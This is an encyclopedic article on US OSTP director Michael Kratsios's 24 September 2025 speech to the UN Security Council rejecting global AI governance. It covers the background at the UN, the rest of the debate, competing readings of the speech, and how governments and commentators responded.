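# Michael Kratsios's September 2025 speech to the UN Security Council rejecting global governance of AI

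## AI at the United Nations and United States policy before September 2025

On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told the United Nations Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of artificial intelligence. He spoke for less than five minutes in an open debate, where states outside the Council may also speak. Four weeks before the speech, the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel and an annual forum on AI, and the United States had not blocked either. Nine months before the speech, a US secretary of state, chairing the same Council, had wanted it to help enforce international norms on AI.

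"Global governance of AI" means rules, standards or institutions meant to apply across countries. Diplomats use the phrase both for yearly conferences with no power over anyone and for a body that could inspect or license AI developers. The arrangements the UN had set up by September 2025 were near the weak end of that range, though several governments had asked for more.

### What the Security Council and the General Assembly can do

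The Security Council has fifteen members and is responsible for international peace and security. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all member states "agree to accept and carry out" its decisions. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, concludes that the Council can bind states without invoking Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that deals with sanctions and force. The Council could therefore, in principle, order every state to act on AI. It similarly used resolution 1540 in 2004 to require all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups.

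The Security Council could not take control of American AI unless the United States voted in favor or at least abstained, so the fear that it might do so has very little legal basis. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, a non-procedural decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the United States cannot use it to keep AI off the agenda, but a discussion creates no obligations.

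Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. But Article 10 of the *UN Charter* only lets the Assembly discuss and recommend, so its resolutions on AI do not bind any state. It can still create bodies, appoint people to them and convene meetings over American objections. A US government that disliked the UN's work on AI therefore had less reason to worry about binding law than about reports, agreed phrases and standards that companies and other governments might come to follow.

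### The first meetings and resolutions, 2023 and 2024

The United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. According to the UN press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to support AI governance. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister wanted an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor the use of AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not leave AI development solely to private firms. The US representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, kept to voluntary measures: talks with leading companies, principles for the design and use of automated systems, and a political declaration on military AI that other states could endorse.

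Guterres then appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Before it had finished its work, the United States wrote Resolution 78/265, the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI. The library record for the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) dates it to 21 March 2024, though one speaker in the September 2025 debate gave the year as 2023. The Assembly adopted it without a vote. China was not among the sponsors of the draft circulated on 11 March but had joined by the time of adoption, when DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) counted 123 co-sponsors besides the United States.

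The UN General Assembly draft covered only non-military AI. In it, states encouraged one another to develop "regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks" for AI and pressed for safeguards and standards that would work across borders. They also called on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The US representative said when introducing the text that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

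The Biden administration nevertheless did not want the UN in charge of AI governance. A month later, *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reported on a confidential paper that US diplomats had given to other governments. The Advisory Body had just proposed a scientific panel reporting every six months, an annual high-level meeting on governance, a forum for technical standards, a small AI office in the UN secretariat and a fund starting at $10 billion. In the paper, the United States called proposals for new bodies or funds of any kind "premature". It doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions, and did not accept that the UN should be at the centre of international work on AI. It preferred to strengthen existing agencies.

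Lynch also reported that in the summer of 2023 Guterres had floated an agency to monitor and verify the peaceful use of AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This was the most ambitious idea UN officials had floated and the closest to centralized control. By the spring of 2024, Guterres's own advisers had conceded that it was premature, and nobody at the UN was building it.

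At the Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024, member states adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad political declaration, with an annex called the Global Digital Compact. *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists the four aims of the Compact's AI objective: scientific understanding of where AI is going, compatibility between countries' governance approaches, help for developing countries, and transparency with human oversight. To serve these aims, the states adopted the smaller proposals, deciding to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States had called such initiatives premature in April but accepted them in September. Guterres later described the Compact as the first universally endorsed framework on AI governance,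 but this was a slight exaggeration because Argentina had dissociated itself from the Pact and its annexes.

American enthusiasm peaked on 19 December 2024, when the United States convened the Council's second formal meeting on AI, chaired by Secretary of State Antony Blinken. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), lists what Washington had done: voluntary commitments from American companies, a Group of Seven code of conduct for developers, a network of national AI safety institutes, military guidelines backed by nearly 60 governments, and a treaty on AI and human rights that the United States had signed with the European Union and nine other countries. Blinken then said that the Council's members should use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI".

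Blinken proposed no resolution, inspectors or timetable to back up the word "enforce," which is strong language in a body that can issue binding orders. The United States could also have vetoed any such measure. Other speakers were more specific. Mozambique's minister asked for legally binding standards on AI in armed conflict, and Ecuador's foreign minister spoke of eventually adopting a new international regulatory body for the physical components of AI.

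Five days after Blinken's meeting, the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI, drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea, affirming that international law applies in full to AI in war. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) describes a Council still divided over its own role on AI. Some members thought the Council had to keep up with the technology to anticipate threats. Others wanted to leave the subject to the Assembly and specialist forums, and Russia in particular objected to pre-empting existing talks on autonomous weapons and information security.

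### Washington changes course, January to July 2025

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. His administration's new position on AI regulation became visible on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The United States then declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration. Vance did not rule out international rules, but asked for regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by Laura Caroli and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, similarly notes that US officials had not explicitly rejected global governance at the time of the summit.

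In March, Kratsios took over OSTP, which advises the president on science and technology and coordinates policy across federal agencies. He had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and then a managing director at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. The first Trump administration had accepted international principles on AI as long as they were voluntary. In 2019 it endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and in 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI.

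In July 2025 Kratsios was one of three officials who signed the administration's AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. Its third pillar, on international diplomacy and security, includes an item titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". According to CSIS's summary, the Plan's complaint was that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that the Chinese Communist Party had growing influence over them. The Plan directed the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to press for approaches that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence. An executive order on AI exports, issued the same month, aimed at worldwide adoption of American AI technology along with American standards and governance models.

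China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American plan. It treated the UN as the main forum for AI governance, and China also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. From then on, the question of how much authority the UN should have over AI was hard to separate from the rivalry between the United States and China.

### Resolution 79/325 and the American reservations

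Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue, which began on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) is four pages long and contains little that resembles control over AI.

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States, which has the leading AI companies, can have at most two seats. Members must disclose financial and other conflicts of interest, and UN employees cannot serve. Each year the Panel is to produce one report summarizing existing research on the opportunities,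 risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can present evidence to governments but cannot recommend what they should do.

The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. It is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, help for countries that lack computing power and skills, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the compatibility of national approaches. Each session ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, not a negotiated text. The Assembly excluded military AI from both bodies in the preamble to its resolution, so their work falls largely outside the Security Council's remit.

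Only paragraph 8 points towards anything firmer. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These would contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session opening in 2027, when states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

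The extra cost was also modest. A secretariat official put it at $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year afterwards, excluding travel and the meetings themselves, whose cost nobody could yet estimate. These figures come from *General Assembly* (2025), the UN's automatic and unofficial transcript of the session, which also records delegations' statements after the adoption. Many delegations had wanted more. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for comprehensive international frameworks. Iran regretted that the Dialogue would not negotiate an outcome every two years, and the European Union said it was "not entirely satisfied".

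The American representative thanked the negotiators for steering the text to consensus, but said that progress lay in "sovereignty and independence, not global governance nor technocratic control" and that the United States would reject efforts by global bodies "to assert undue influence over AI governance". The representative argued that overregulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation and makes censorship more likely. The United States regarded the new Panel as a non-binding scientific process. It saw no need for the "common understandings" in paragraph 8, which it thought would spoil the new Dialogue as a place for frank discussion. It also dissociated itself from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and called the agenda behind those goals "soft global governance" at odds with American sovereignty.

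The explicit rejection of global governance therefore predates Kratsios's speech by a month, which somewhat weakens CSIS's description of the speech as a sharp break. The rejection was easy to miss because the United Nations' press summary of the session, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, does not mention the American statement about AI. The word "undue" also left room for some influence that Washington might find acceptable, and the delegation's conduct that morning fits this milder reading. The United States did not ask for a vote on AI, but it demanded a recorded vote on the next item, a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. It lost that vote 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions.

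## The debate of 24 September 2025 and what Kratsios said

The Security Council debated AI four weeks after the American delegation recorded those reservations, in the week when heads of state gather in New York for the General Assembly. South Korea held the Council's presidency, which rotates monthly, and had chosen AI as the subject of its main event. President Lee Jae Myung chaired the meeting on the afternoon of 24 September, and was the first Korean president to chair the Council, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Council's two earlier meetings on AI had been briefings, so this was its first open debate on the subject. It drew so many speakers that it ran into a third day, as one of them remarked at the resumed session, according to a United Nations transcript.

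In *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, South Korea's ambassador, Cha (2025), invited states to exchange views, describe their own approaches to responsible AI and consider what role the Council might play. One of Cha's guiding questions was how the Council could address the risks of misuse "through its tools and mandates", which is the concept note's closest reference to the Council's binding powers. Cha proposed no resolution, new body or rule, and asked speakers to keep to three minutes. Lee went a little further in a short statement before the debate, saying it was time to seek "new governance" to match the threats from AI, according to Asia Business Daily.

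### The briefings

Secretary-General António Guterres spoke first and set out four priorities. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, includes them in full. He began with human control over the use of force. He wanted a legally binding ban, by 2026, on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He then called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", the phrase in his briefing closest to what Kratsios would reject. This call covered all AI systems in principle, since Guterres said they must comply with international law from design to decommissioning, but his examples were mostly military: legal reviews, human accountability, safeguards against misuse and more transparency in conflict zones.

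Guterres's other two priorities were protecting information from AI-generated deception during conflicts and helping poorer countries obtain training, computing power and public infrastructure. He also praised the new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue as "practical tools". He did not ask for an inspectorate or a regulator. The only legally binding instrument he wanted was the weapons ban, which states would have to negotiate among themselves.

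Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, spoke by video. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. He told the Council that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five or ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people. He described three risks from the report. Very capable models could concentrate economic, political or military power in a few companies, countries or individuals. Malicious users could find it easier to develop chemical and biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. And people could irreversibly lose control of advanced AI, which he thought governments should plan for even if the probability was small.

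Bengio asked for more than the UN had set up. He wanted governments to have "substantial visibility and control" over advances in AI, and he supported a call that more than 200 experts and former leaders had made that week for international "red lines" that no developer or state should cross. Because countries may not trust each other, he thought any agreement would have to be verifiable, as nuclear agreements are, and he described work on software and hardware that might make this possible. This would be international control over AI, but governments would exercise it by agreeing to check on one another, and Bengio did not propose a central authority to run it.

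The last briefer, Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, spoke about access. Developers had mostly relied on scaling, which means training ever larger systems with more data and computing power, so a handful of companies in a few countries built the most advanced models. Choi proposed hardly any regulation and instead wanted governments and international bodies to fund research into smaller systems that learn from less data, to share datasets and computing power, and to train researchers from countries that the current approach leaves out.

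### The speech in order

Kratsios spoke directly after Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, who had just endorsed a central role for the UN in global AI governance. The speakers seem to have gone in order of rank, so the contrast was probably an accident.

Kratsios started with American leadership, saying that the United States was committed to "the most innovative AI ecosystem in the world" and that the administration believed it had to make sure AI benefited its own citizens and safeguarded their liberty. He listed the three pillars of the AI Action Plan and then turned to military uses, the part of the speech closest to the subject of the debate. He said AI would give "war fighters and statesmen alike" faster decisions and a better grasp of events. He accepted that improper use could also erode deterrence, have destabilizing effects and "reinforce systems of political control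 and social engineering".

Kratsios offered American law as the safeguard against these dangers. He said the United States would hold its national security AI to the privacy, civil liberties and transparency standards in its own laws, and that American companies were making AI systems more reliable. He did not mention international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, or the political declaration on military AI that American representatives had promoted in the same chamber in 2023 and 2024. This leaves a gap in his argument, because American law does not restrain other countries' armies, and a government worried about destabilizing uses of AI presumably worries most about its rivals.

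Kratsios then said that the United States "totally" rejected every effort by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". His alternative was "responsible diffusion", the spread of AI through use. He said a flourishing future depended on free and dutiful citizens, the "prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and sovereign, independent countries, not on "bureaucratic management". He added that broad overregulation "incentivizes centralization", stifles innovation and increases the danger that people will use AI for "tyranny and conquest".

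Much of this repeated the American statement of 26 August in the General Assembly, which had warned of censorship as the result of overregulation. Kratsios instead warned of tyranny and conquest, which are much worse, but he offered no more support for this claim than his colleague had for the earlier one.

Kratsios then attacked "ideological fixations on social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk", which he called dangers to progress and obstacles to using AI responsibly. Existential risk here means the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. Bengio had described that possibility to the same audience earlier in the afternoon, and Kratsios did not engage with his evidence. He had more in common with Bengio on the other two risks, since "systems of political control" are a form of concentrated power and destabilizing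 military uses are a form of misuse. He dismissed only loss of control, by calling the concern ideological. He could instead have pointed to the uncertainty, which Bengio himself admitted, or argued that precautions would be too burdensome.

Kratsios ended the speech by saying that the United States wanted to make American AI the "global gold standard" and to help allies and trade partners build "their own sovereign AI ecosystems with secure American technology", using the full-stack packages in the American AI export programme. He had explained the reasoning two months earlier in Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*. The Chinese company Huawei had installed its 5G equipment in much of the world's telephone networks, and many countries found it too cumbersome to replace even when they heard about the security concerns, so the United States needed to make its AI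 the default early. Kratsios (2025) put the aim more politely in August, when he told Asia-Pacific ministers in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* that the United States wished to be the "global partner of choice".

A country that runs its public services on American chips, models and software also adopts many American technical standards, so the export programme is a way of shaping AI across borders. The buyer can refuse, an important difference from a binding UN decision, but the 5G example suggests that refusing gets harder once the equipment is in place. Kratsios closed by calling on all members of the Council "to do the same", presumably meaning that they should pursue prosperity through deals and diplomacy. Taken literally, the request was odd, because China was the only other member with much prospect of exporting a full set of AI technology.

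### "And" or "in"

The speech's central sentence exists in two versions. The UN's verbatim record, the official text of the meeting, has "centralized control *and* global governance of AI". The automatic transcript and the UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, have "centralized control *in* global governance of AI".

What Kratsios rejected depends on whether "centralized control" and "global governance" are joined by "in" or "and". With "in", he objected to centralized control within global governance, so other kinds of global governance could continue, whereas with "and" he rejected both centralized control and global governance.

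Kratsios almost certainly said "and" rather than "in". The two words sound alike when someone speaks quickly, and the UN marks both the transcript and the press summary as unofficial. The transcription software also made errors that afternoon, such as rendering Yoshua Bengio as "Joshua Vencio". Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* (2025) printed the sentence with "and" six days later, as did an analysis of the debate by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The best evidence is the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), its delegation's prepared text of 27 October for the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. It described rejecting attempts to assert "centralized control and global governance over AI" as the president's "clearly stated policy".

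Even the correct version is somewhat unclear. "Assert" applies to both halves of the phrase, so Kratsios could have meant to reject only global governance that an international body imposes on states. A yearly conference does not impose governance on anyone. The grammar therefore rules out the mildest interpretation but leaves open how far the rejection went.

### A narrow reading and a broad one

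Kratsios's speech can be read narrowly, as refusing to let any international body give orders about AI, or broadly, as rejecting any UN role in AI governance. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, took roughly the narrow reading, that the UN was not going to dictate American AI policy. WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* leaned towards the broad one, reporting that the United States rejected all attempts to institute global governance of AI.

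Several facts favour the narrow reading. Kratsios mentioned neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue, though Guterres had praised both that afternoon and Kratsios could easily have denounced them. The United States had allowed both to be created a month earlier, and it had called the panel non-binding, which makes the panel hard to describe as centralized control. Kratsios also spoke well of cooperation between statesmen, and one pillar of the plan he was promoting is about diplomacy. His wording was in one respect milder than that of the August statement, which had opposed even "undue influence" by global bodies.

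On the narrow reading, Kratsios had almost nothing to reject, because nobody at the UN was building an agency with power over AI developers and the United States had a veto in the Security Council. Some governments did want binding rules, so he might have been warning against future proposals, but "all efforts" suggests he thought such efforts were already under way. His list of what should guide AI includes citizens, statesmen and nations, but no international institution.

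The October statement supports the same reading. It called efforts to control AI "through the UN or other global bodies" counterproductive, without using the word "centralized". The delegation added that it stood ready "to engage with countries" to foster innovation, which is an offer to work with countries rather than through an organisation. By February 2026, Kratsios had shortened what he was rejecting to "global governance of AI" (AFP, 2026).

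A position between the two readings fits all of this. On this reading, the United States would tolerate UN bodies that study AI or host discussions about it, but would oppose any that try to settle what governments or companies should do, even through non-binding agreed language. It drew the same line in August, when it accepted the Panel but objected to the "common understandings" that the Dialogue is supposed to produce. If that is right, the speech rejected much more than binding control, but it did not commit Washington to boycotting or abolishing anything.

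### From regulation to centralization

Kratsios gave no example of regulation that had centralized AI, and did not say how it would happen. His wording also makes the claim easier to accept than it should be. "Overregulation" means too much regulation, so almost everyone can agree that it is bad while disagreeing about whether a particular rule is excessive.

The step could work in at least two ways. First, a large company can spread the cost of compliance, such as lawyers, audits and tests, over far more customers than a small one can, so heavy regulation may leave the market to a few giants. Second, rules need someone to enforce them, and an authority that decides who may build advanced AI holds a great deal of power. A bad government could use that power to silence opponents or keep the best systems for itself. A global authority would be worse in one way, because developers would have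 nowhere else to go. Rules could also lead to conquest if they bind law-abiding countries but not their rivals, because the wrong side could end up with the better weapons.

These are serious arguments against some proposals, especially a worldwide licensing agency, but they have much less force against what the UN had created. The Scientific Panel cannot license or fine anyone or recommend policies, so it imposes no compliance costs that could drive out small companies. Governments can also write rules that exempt small developers and apply strict requirements only to the few companies that train the largest models. A national regulator can entrench big companies or abuse its powers just as well as an international one, so the arguments do not by themselves show that governance should stay national.

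AI had also become concentrated without any global regulation. Choi attributed this to the amount of data and computing power that scaling requires. Bengio feared that the technology itself would add to the concentration, because whoever had the most capable models could use them to gain further advantages. If they are right, leaving AI alone can also lead to centralization, and Kratsios would have needed to show that regulation is more dangerous. He may have thought that competition between American companies, and between countries using their technology, would keep power dispersed, but he did not argue this.

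The same disagreement appears in how the two men used the word "sovereignty". Kratsios saw international bodies as the threat to it, while Bengio warned governments not to cede "our collective human and national sovereignty to companies or the models they deploy". A country could lose control in both ways, but the remedies are harder to combine. The verifiable agreements Bengio wanted would require states to let outsiders check what they and their companies were doing, which on Kratsios's view is a loss of sovereignty. Bengio would reply that a government has already lost sovereignty if it cannot see what AI companies are building.

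For most countries, the export programme makes this problem worse. A state that buys a full-stack package can keep its data at home and write its own laws, and it may well get more capable AI than it could have built. But it also depends on a few foreign companies for chips, models and updates, and on a foreign government that can restrict exports. Kratsios called the result a "sovereign AI ecosystem", though it is much less independent of the United States than of the UN.

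### Trump's proposal of the day before

On 23 September, the day before the debate, President Trump asked for international cooperation on AI in his speech to the General Assembly. He said his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", as quoted in *At the U.N., Trump Proclaims Strong Will to Lead Global Fight* (2025), a post on Foreign Policy Blogs. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate of its own, so this was potentially a large change. Trump planned to meet other leaders about it, according to NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025). He also said, "Hopefully the UN can play a constructive role", as quoted in dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*.

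The two speeches are consistent, since Trump wanted to use AI to enforce a treaty on another subject, while Kratsios was rejecting international authority over AI. Trump's proposal is still evidence against the broadest reading of Kratsios, because it shows that the administration could imagine the UN helping with a project involving both AI and international security. The October statement likewise predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements.

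Trump and Kratsios differed more in tone. UNN's *Trump called on all countries to stop developing biological weapons* reports that Trump also told the Assembly that AI could be a huge threat. That remark fits poorly with Kratsios's speech, which treated talk of existential risk as an ideological fixation, though the remark does not amount to endorsing Bengio's worries about loss of control.

Kratsios did not mention the verification system, although the Council would have been a natural place to explain it. For it to be a system that "everyone can trust", governments would have to agree on which laboratories and data the AI could examine, who would run it, how other countries could test it for errors or hidden bias, and what would happen when a state disputed a finding against it. China and Russia would be unlikely to accept an American model's findings on American terms. The United States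 would have to negotiate international rules for at least one AI system to build what Trump described.

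## How governments and commentators responded in 2025

Most governments in the Security Council debate wanted some form of international governance for AI, which put them at odds with Kratsios. Most were probably not replying to him, since ministers bring prepared texts to such meetings and several spoke before he did.

### The rest of the first afternoon

Panama, Sierra Leone, Pakistan and China spoke before Kratsios. Panama and Sierra Leone asked for an international framework, and Pakistan wanted governance anchored in the UN. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another.

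China's Ma Zhaoxu, who backed a central role for the UN, also criticised "unilateralism and protectionism" and "high fences around a small yard". CSIS takes this as a clear reference to American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Ma was therefore attacking American trade policy minutes before Kratsios defended American AI policy. Both men were courting countries that cannot build advanced AI themselves, with China promising them a say in the rules and the United States offering them the technology.

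Denmark and France, both American allies, spoke after Kratsios. Denmark supported a cohesive global framework and France a common governance architecture. Both took a position he had just rejected, although their phrases could mean anything from shared principles to a treaty.

Russia doubted that AI belonged in the Security Council, but it welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Kratsios objected more broadly to what international bodies might do about AI in any forum. Because Russia also has a veto, a binding Council decision on AI would have been unlikely even if the United States had supported one.

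### Two more days of debate

The Council resumed the debate on 25 September and finished it the next day. Nobody mentions Kratsios's speech in the United Nations transcripts of these two sittings. Delegates could have responded to it, since Pakistan asked for the floor at the very end to rebut India, and Israel complained about delegations that had criticised its use of AI in Gaza.

The silence may not mean much, since speaking time was short and some governments had reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Germany's representative spoke of "peace efforts led by President Trump", and the Democratic Republic of the Congo's minister cited an American-brokered agreement with Rwanda.

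Canada came closest to a rebuke. Its representative warned that geopolitical rivalry could lead states to "eschew cooperation in favor of domination", according to the United Nations transcript of the final sitting, and said the Council had an important role in the global governance of AI. Canada named no country, and the warning could apply to China or Russia as well as the United States. Kenya's minister similarly said that "unilateral ambition" could not be allowed to shape AI in warfare, also without naming a country.

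Israel came closest to supporting the United States. It asked for a "cautious and measured approach" to limits on military AI and argued that the technology could help armies comply with international humanitarian law. But its comments covered only military uses, and it said it valued inclusive multilateral discussions. India warned against stigmatizing technologies and restricting access to them, yet it supported collective efforts to regulate military AI. The United Arab Emirates called strategic AI partnerships essential, which is close to the American pitch, but in the same speech it asked for strong guardrails and firm international responses to misuse.

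Governments meant very different things by governance. Most of the calls for binding law concerned weapons. Ecuador, Costa Rica and the Holy See wanted a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and the Holy See also wanted an immediate moratorium. Ukraine's foreign minister quoted President Zelensky's appeal for global rules on AI in weapons, although Ukraine was using AI in air defence.

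A few proposals went beyond weapons. Guatemala's foreign minister suggested that the Council consider red lines against AI that improves itself recursively, replicates on its own or helps people create weapons of mass destruction. Lithuania wanted the Council to impose targeted sanctions on those who misuse AI to threaten peace. Belarus endorsed China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization and hoped for early agreement on mechanisms for general control of AI.

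These proposals are better examples of what Kratsios rejected than anything the UN had created. If the Council made Guatemala's red lines binding, they would limit what American companies could build, which could fairly be called centralized control. But Guatemala offered no draft, and the United States could have vetoed one. Washington might not even have objected to the content of the red lines, since Trump had said two days earlier that he wanted to use AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons. Kratsios's argument was about who should set limits, and it leaves open whether these limits are sensible.

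Other governments asked for much less. Thailand called non-binding international guidelines a practical first step. Japan pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched in 2023 and which produced the Group of Seven's code of conduct for developers. Since February 2025 a reporting framework has tracked how companies apply that code. Singapore mainly wanted the Council to share experience and build confidence between states, but its foreign minister would not rule out a role for the Council in coordinating responses if an AI-related incident led countries towards war.

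Kratsios had presented faster military decisions as a benefit of AI, but several speakers thought speed was part of the danger. Costa Rica's minister said faster decisions would increase the risk of miscalculation and involuntary escalation, and El Salvador's representative worried that they would leave less opportunity to calm a crisis. The chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross was sceptical of the claimed benefits more generally. She recalled that promoters had called chemical weapons more benign than artillery in the First World War, and blinding lasers less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. The bad record of earlier weapons is a good reason to want evidence from someone other than AI's promoters, though it does not prove that AI will be as harmful.

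Developing countries raised a different concern, dependence on foreign technology, which bears directly on the American export programme. Kenya's minister said poorer countries were supplying data and talent while remaining dependent on foreign technology, and that they must be "co-authors, not mere rule takers". Nepal's representative listed reliance on foreign platforms among the country's constraints. An American full-stack package would give such countries more computing power but no say in the rules. Even Saudi Arabia, which was building AI infrastructure with major technology companies, warned about systems developed without binding regulatory frameworks.

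### The launch of the Global Dialogue

While ministers were still speaking in the Security Council on the afternoon of 25 September, a meeting in the Trusteeship Council Chamber launched the Global Dialogue. According to the UN's concept note, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025), 118 countries take no part in any of the prominent international initiatives on AI governance. This is the UN's best argument for being involved, since the countries left out of smaller groups will also use AI and live with its effects.

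At the launch, Guterres called the UN "the world's principal venue for collective focus" on AI. A US administration of either party was unlikely to accept that description, but his goals were less contentious. He wanted safe and trustworthy systems, open innovation and national rules that work together, and he said the Dialogue would complement the work of the OECD and the Group of Seven.

Guterres called the launch of the global dialogue on AI governance "multilateralism at its best", according to the United Nations' *UNGA80 / AI GOVERNANCE GLOBAL DIALOGUE* (2025). Latvia's foreign minister, who addressed the Security Council the same day, delivered the EU's statement (European Union, 2025) and called the occasion a milestone, despite the EU's earlier reservations. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* reports that Guterres had also opened the call for candidates for the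 Scientific Panel.

The US government did not attend the launch, according to CSIS, but the American companies Microsoft and Meta did. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke about closing the gap between countries and about how private investment could help build infrastructure. Meta also wanted public-private cooperation, and it encouraged other countries to follow the example of the US government's AI Action Plan.

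Washington tolerated the new forum, but its absence from the launch suggests that it did not want to lend the forum prestige. The absence did not amount to a boycott of the Dialogue, which had yet to hold its first session.

Kratsios spoke to the Security Council the day before the Global Dialogue was launched, but some coverage blurred the two meetings. Axios quoted him while describing the week in which "the first Global Dialogue" took place, so a reader could easily think he had denounced the Dialogue at its own launch.

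Many of the governments that supported the Dialogue also stressed sovereignty, as CSIS observes. They invoked it to claim influence within the UN, especially over who would sit on the Scientific Panel, rather than to reject global governance as Kratsios had. Many Western states instead wanted independent experts chosen on merit. A panel that governments controlled would be a less useful source of evidence, so this dispute mattered more to the UN's credibility than the US absence from the launch.

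On 31 December 2025, the Security Council's four European Union members returned to the subject. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI on what was the last day of Slovenia's two-year term. They spoke only for themselves, so they did not need American agreement, and their statement could not bind anyone.

### Was the United States alone?

CSIS judged that the United States was "alone in pushing back", which is true only of its rejection of global governance as such. Russia welcomed both new UN bodies, and Israel's caution was limited to military AI. But Russia, Brazil and India, like the United States, resisted a larger role for the Security Council. Brazil told the final sitting that the General Assembly remained the appropriate forum for making international policy on AI, and India wanted states to settle arms control questions in the forums that already handle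 them.

CSIS overstates Kratsios's position when it describes the speech as strong opposition to "any and all" multilateral initiatives on AI governance, including voluntary compacts, which he did not mention. Its view that he wanted to minimize the role of international bodies is better supported, since his speech gave them no role.

The Lexington Institute welcomed the speech as notice that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, but that was already true. A stronger defence is that non-binding language can lead to binding rules. Governments copy agreed phrases into their laws and companies build to the rules of the strictest large market, so an American developer could end up following rules that Congress never passed. It may therefore make sense to object before the phrases become familiar.

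But this defence is also an argument for attending. CSIS thinks the American rejection adds to a leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill. The United States would have been only one voice among 193 in the Dialogue, and joining could have made the forum look more authoritative. But the Dialogue ends in a co-chairs' summary, which cannot impose much on participants, so the United States could have argued against Chinese proposals there with little risk.

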